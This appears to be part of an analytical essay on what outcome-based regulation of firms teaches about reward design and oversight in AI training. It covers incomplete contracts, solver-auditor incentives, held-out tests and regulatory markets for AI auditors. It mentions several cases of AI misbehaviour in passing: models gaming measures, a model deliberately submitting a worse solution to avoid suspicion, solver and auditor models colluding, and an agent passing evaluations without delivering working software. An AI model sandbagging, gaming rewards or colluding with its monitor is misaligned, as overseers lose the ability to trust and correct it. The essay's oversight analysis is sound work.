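Insurers, water companies and hospitals are very different from language models, so applying their experience to AI training relies on an argument from analogy:

1. With firms, outcome measures exposed some harms that process rules had missed, but they also led to gaming.
2. Both happened because an overseer wanted good results, could measure only some of them, and acted on the measures.
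3. A developer training a model is in the same position.
4. No difference between firms and models changes what follows.

Experiments have shown AI models gaming measures of both outcomes and processes, so the conclusion about gaming hardly depends on the analogy with firms. Outcome data helped the FCA find harm in GAP insurance, but it is less certain that such data would help AI developers find harm. The fourth premise is false as stated. Some differences between models and firms make outcome oversight riskier for models, and others make it safer.

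### Rewards as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues for the third premise in detail by comparing the reward in AI training to a contract. A complete contract would specify what each side owes in every possible situation, which is practically impossible. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 may not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. People leave such gaps because they can't foresee everything, because working out the details takes effort, and because a court couldn't verify some of the facts. Developers leave gaps in rewards for the first two reasons too, but their third reason is instead that no known training method can teach some of their goals.

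Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore regard imperfect rewards as routine and largely unavoidable. Drawing on Holmstrom and Milgrom, they advise developers to consider rewarding an easily measured outcome less than is possible, or not at all. For example, cooperation with other drivers is hard to reward, so a self-driving car with a large reward for speed may stop making room for them. The developer might then give speed less weight.

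The comparison with firms fails where a contract is incomplete, because people take account of things the contract leaves out. Suppose someone pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The worker walks round it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because breaking it could mean paying damages, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would ignore the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to this problem will require AI that can predict which actions a community would condemn and that assigns negative value to those actions.

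The Consumer Duty relies on the same ability when it leaves an insurer to work out what a prudent firm would do. Current language models could often work this out too, since they have learned from much human writing about right and wrong, but they may not act on it. The Claude Mythos model that submitted a deliberately worse solution to avoid suspicion could evidently predict what a checker would object to.

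*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) fairly describes this work as mostly a conceptual framework. The work shows that contracts and rewards fail for similar reasons, but not that they fail equally often or equally badly.

### Fear of penalties

A firm can read a rule and obey it for fear of a fine, even if no firm has ever been fined under it. Ordinary reinforcement learning changes a model only in response to what the model did and the reward it got. A penalty for a rare kind of fraud therefore has no effect if the model never tries the fraud in training, or if the monitor never catches it. Developers can't rely on a severe but rarely used penalty to deter a model, as regulators sometimes can with firms.

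Training can remove a model's bad tendency, whereas a fined insurer still wants the profit. But training can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, gives the example of a model that is trained on insecure computer code and learns to write it, but also starts advising people who are unhappy with their spouses to hire a hitman. A fine for slow claims handling is unlikely to cause such unrelated misconduct by an insurer.

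Some models may come to resemble firms more closely. The experiments on OpenAI's o3 suggest that reinforcement learning can lead a model to act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Stated rules and penalties might then influence such a model directly, which would make the experience with firms, including their fraud, more relevant. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* points out that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can respond to it, so developers should measure the response instead of assuming it.

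Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, applied the economics of law enforcement to training without assuming that a model thinks about punishment. They say that training "incentivizes" a behaviour when it makes the behaviour more likely. In their basic setup, one model, the solver, answers questions, and another, the auditor, decides which answers to check. Neither can gain by changing its behaviour when

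$$p_{\text{good}} = \frac{c-a}{c+f}, \qquad p_{\text{audit}} = \frac{g}{d}.$$

Here $p_{\text{good}}$ is the share of good answers and $p_{\text{audit}}$ is the share of all answers that the auditor checks. The auditor's reward rises by $c$ when it catches a bad answer, and falls by $f$ for a false alarm and by $a$ for each check. The solver gains $g$ from giving a bad answer, and $d$ is the difference between its reward for a good answer and its reward for a bad one that the auditor catches. Suppose $c$ is 1, $f$ is 0.6 and $g$ is 0.5.

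| | Solver's penalty ($d$) | Cost of a check ($a$) | Answers checked | Good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.2 | 50% | 50% |
| Heavier penalty | 2 | 0.2 | 25% | 50% |
| Cheaper checks | 1 | 0.04 | 50% | 60% |

Doubling the penalty doesn't improve the answers in the end. It discourages bad answers at first, but then the auditor finds fewer of them and checks less often, so the solver can give more bad answers without being caught. Making checks easier does improve the answers. The same could happen with a regulator whose inspectors get credit mainly for the violations they find.

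Training doesn't reliably settle at this balance, so Agarwal and colleagues used a program to keep adjusting the rewards as the two models learned. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced coding hallucinations by 52% compared with the best alternatives they tried, and on a separate benchmark by 32% compared with a fixed reward. These results come from one small model, but they suggest that theories of enforcement can be useful in training even if the model has no fear of being caught.

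### More attempts and better experiments

A training run can try far more strategies than a firm can. Suppose a trick turns up once in every 10,000 attempts. A firm that tries five new ways of working each year for ten years has about a 0.5% chance of finding it. A model that makes 100,000 attempts is almost certain to find it. Each time the trick then earns a high reward, training makes it more common.

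This exaggerates the difference, because managers don't try things at random, and the FCA's 35,500 firms would make nearly 1.8 million attempts between them. But a trick has to spread between firms through consultants or staff who change jobs, which takes time and gives the regulator a chance to hear of it. Other things being equal, an imperfect outcome measure is therefore more dangerous as a training reward than as a rule for firms.

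Developers also have better ways than regulators to find out what a measure does. They can train the same model twice, once with the measure in the reward and once without it, and compare the results. Regulators usually have to look for a similar group of firms or products that a rule happened not to cover. Wang and Huang note that AI agents' behaviour is perfectly replicable, unlike that of human subjects, and suggest using them to test economic theories of incentives. However, large training runs cost too much to repeat often, and small ones may not show what a larger model would do.

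Another advantage is that developers can keep some tests out of training altogether. Regulators can do something similar with mystery shopping and surprise inspections, but firms know roughly what the inspectors will look for. But held-out tests lose some of their value when developers use them to choose between models. Suppose 20 versions of a model are equally good, and chance makes their scores on a held-out test vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer releases the version with the highest score, that score will be about 3.7 points too high on average, even though no version trained on the test.

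Access to a model's internals is a less certain advantage. Probes can detect some hacking, but Hadfield points out that people can't currently interpret the hundreds of billions of steps in a model's software. A firm's internal records are in ordinary language. Southern Water's emails, for example, showed that its staff had made it look as if there was no flow. A model may leave no readable record of its goals.

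### Complaints, colleagues and compensation

When an insurer treats people badly, some of them complain or switch to a competitor. There are no customers when an AI is trained on set problems, so the developer learns only what the tests measure. Users can complain after release, but like policyholders, they often don't know they got a bad result.

Losing customers hurts a firm directly, but it affects a model only if something links the loss to the model. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) describes an AI agent that values both its firm's expected profit and a score from an unauthorised task, such as passing evaluations without delivering the intended software. Market prices can discipline this agent because it values profit. An agent that valued only the score would keep doing the unauthorised task until someone retrained or replaced the agent.

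Firms also employ people who may object to wrongdoing or report it. This safeguard is unreliable, as the Southern Water case showed, but a fraud that needs many people's cooperation runs some risk of exposure. Copies of one model are likely to share faults, so one copy may not object to what another does. Developers can use a different model as a monitor, but Agarwal and colleagues warn that a solver and an auditor may collude, much as supervisors sometimes do with the organisations they oversee.

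Finding harm late is more acceptable when the victims can be compensated. Firms could repay customers to whom they had mis-sold PPI, and an insurer can still pay a claim that a person or a model wrongly rejected. But no payment can undo an attack with a biological weapon that an AI model helped someone build.

This difference depends on the kind of harm, not on whether a firm or a model causes it. A chemical plant can also cause irreversible harm, and governments require evidence from clinical trials before a company may sell a new medicine. The evidence from consumer finance mostly concerns financial losses, so it is a better guide to AI that handles insurance claims than to AI that could cause a catastrophe.

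### Governments overseeing developers

In all these comparisons, the developer corresponds to the regulator and the model to the firm. They are easy to confuse with another comparison, in which a government oversees a developer. That one is much closer to consumer regulation, because an AI developer is itself a firm. It has customers and staff, and it can understand rules, fear fines and falsify its records.

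| Evidence | Developer overseeing a model | Government overseeing a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Training experiments, such as those on MONA | Direct, but mostly from simple tasks | Suggests what to ask of developers, not whether they would comply |
| Harms found in insurance data | Weak, because set training tasks have no customers | Useful where harms are common and measurable |
| Gaming by pension funds, Southern Water and hospitals | Suggestive, but AI experiments are better evidence | Strong, especially where developers report their own results |

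*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes a scheme for this second relationship, and *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes it at greater length. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who also co-wrote the paper on incomplete contracts. In the fuller account, a government would set the outcomes it wanted and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which would turn the outcomes into technical requirements, test the company's systems and impose penalties. The government would measure the results and could suspend the regulator's licence if the results were poor.

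The outcome might be a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or, for the most advanced AI models, not making it easier for terrorists to develop biological weapons. Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but all would have to meet the government's standard. Hadfield and Clark hope the chance of profit would attract investors and engineers to AI oversight technology, which governments have struggled to develop themselves.

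Hadfield's more recent paper explains why governments might need the help. They can buy a car and crash it, or have researchers test a medical device, using established science. But private companies hold most of the knowledge about AI, and their staff are obliged to keep it secret. Outsiders can question a model through its public interface, but they can't easily tell how the developer trained it or whether it has changed since they tested it.

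The scheme depends on governments being able to measure outcomes even when they don't know the best way to achieve them. That is plausible for car accidents, which are fairly common, but much less so for rare disasters such as biological attacks. Hadfield and Clark would start with a group of experts who judge whether a regulator's testing warrants "high confidence" that a model is safe. These experts would be judging the quality of the tests, so for the gravest risks the scheme would begin largely as process oversight.

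Hadfield and Clark also recognise that private regulators might go easy on the companies that pay them, and that governments might not supervise these regulators properly. They cite the credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and the underfunded oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. Two or three AI developers would be too few to support a competitive market of regulators, so the scheme may be better suited to the many companies that use AI than to the few that build the most advanced models.

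A 2024 Chinese standard that Hadfield and Clark describe requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Developers must compile the question banks themselves. Combining sharp thresholds with self-produced tests has encouraged gaming elsewhere, although Hadfield and Clark say only that the standard's effect on quality is unknown.

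Recent American laws provide for outside auditors but set no outcomes for them to achieve. Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), but the audits cover the developers' compliance programmes. California's law, signed in September 2026, will let the state designate expert auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. An earlier version of the bill, quoted in a California Assembly analysis, called for expertise in assessing whether AI systems "achieve demonstrable outcomes" that promote safety. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), calls for expertise in assessing risks instead. A draft federal bill would come closer to a regulatory market by requiring large developers to hire licensed auditors, according to DLA Piper (2026).

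The California law lets developers pay their auditors, but not on terms that depend on the findings. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though an auditor who hopes for repeat business still has a reason to be lenient. Even independent investigators may need a developer's resources. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used OpenAI-funded credits to investigate a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face.

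### Lessons and their conditions

Outcome data can give overseers of both firms and AI a reason to investigate. An overseer can use a gap between two sets of test scores, or a rise in rejected claims, to decide where to look, though neither settles who is at fault. But the data must arrive in time, and someone must have the power and the will to act on them. The FCA knew for years that GAP insurance was poor value before it got firms to stop selling it.

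A developer that keeps some measures out of the reward can use them to notice when the rewarded measures have become misleading. The developer also needs to avoid using those unrewarded measures to choose between models, as far as possible, and to replace them once they have influenced many decisions. Governments can apply the same principle by varying their inspections and collecting some data that developers don't produce.

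Using several measures helps if the extra ones cover what the model or firm has an incentive to neglect. A single overall score would be enough if it always matched the developer's real goal, so Wang and Huang go too far in objecting that such a score controls only one direction in the space of possible qualities, however complicated the evaluator is. But when a developer adds ten imperfect measures together, the model can still let one fall and make up for it with another that is easier to raise. Overseers also need to revise their measures using independent evidence, such as a close reading of individual cases. Otherwise they may replace one flawed measure with another.

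After fixing a problem, an overseer should allow time for the effects to show, then check the result with a reasonably accurate measure that the fix did not target. In Google's 2026 training run, for example, a count of how often the model mentioned hacking would have been misleading.

Overseers should require approval in advance where results come late or can't be reversed. This is the hardest lesson to apply, because the approver has to understand a proposal well enough to recognise a bad one, and the system has to ensure that the agent does only what the approver agreed to. In training, the approval must also not depend on the results that follow, as with MONA.

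### Four tasks

| Task | What to reward or judge | What to keep out of the reward | What to approve in advance | What should prompt an inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with tests | Visible tests | Fresh hidden tests, later bug reports | Changes to critical systems | Visible scores rise but hidden ones don't |
| Insurer's claims assistant | Agreement with careful decisions on past claims | Rejections, delays and successful appeals in each group | Rejections of claims | One group starts to do worse |
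| Long-term research | Experts' judgement of each plan | Replications and eventual results | Each major stage | Approved plans do no better than others |
| Irreversible transaction | Rehearsals with simulated money | Surprise test cases | Payments above a limit | Any mistake or near miss |

Coding is the task best suited to outcome rewards, because tests take little effort to run and a developer can write new ones. A gap between passing 95% of the visible tests and 93% of the hidden ones needs little explanation, but if a model passes 99% and 70%, the developer should read the code before training further. Hidden tests will still miss faults that nobody thought to test for, such as a security flaw, so user reports are also useful.

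The claims assistant involves both comparisons, since the insurer oversees the model and the FCA oversees the insurer. Training the assistant to lower the number of complaints would be a mistake, because the assistant could do so by making complaints harder to submit. The insurer should instead use complaints and rejection rates to choose which claims to reread. In at least some cases where the assistant recommends rejection, a handler should decide the claim before seeing that recommendation. The FCA can then ask what the insurer found and whether customers' results improved.

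In long-term research, experts have to judge most plans before anyone knows the results, but they should still find out later whether they judged well. This is difficult if only approved plans go ahead, because nobody learns what the rejected ones would have achieved. A research organisation could let a small, random share of the rejected plans proceed, provided they were inexpensive and harmless. If these did as well as the approved plans, the experts' approval would be a poor signal for training a model.

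For transactions, the value of approval depends on the size of the possible loss. Suppose an AI agent sends one payment in 10,000 to a fraudster, and a check that costs £1 would stop 80% of these. The check would save an average of £3.20 on a £40,000 payment, which justifies its cost, but less than a penny on a £20 payment. The bank may also be able to refund the customer, even if it can't recall the money. If an agent could publish instructions for making a dangerous virus, however, a refund could not undo the harm, so a person should approve every such release even if mistakes were extremely rare.
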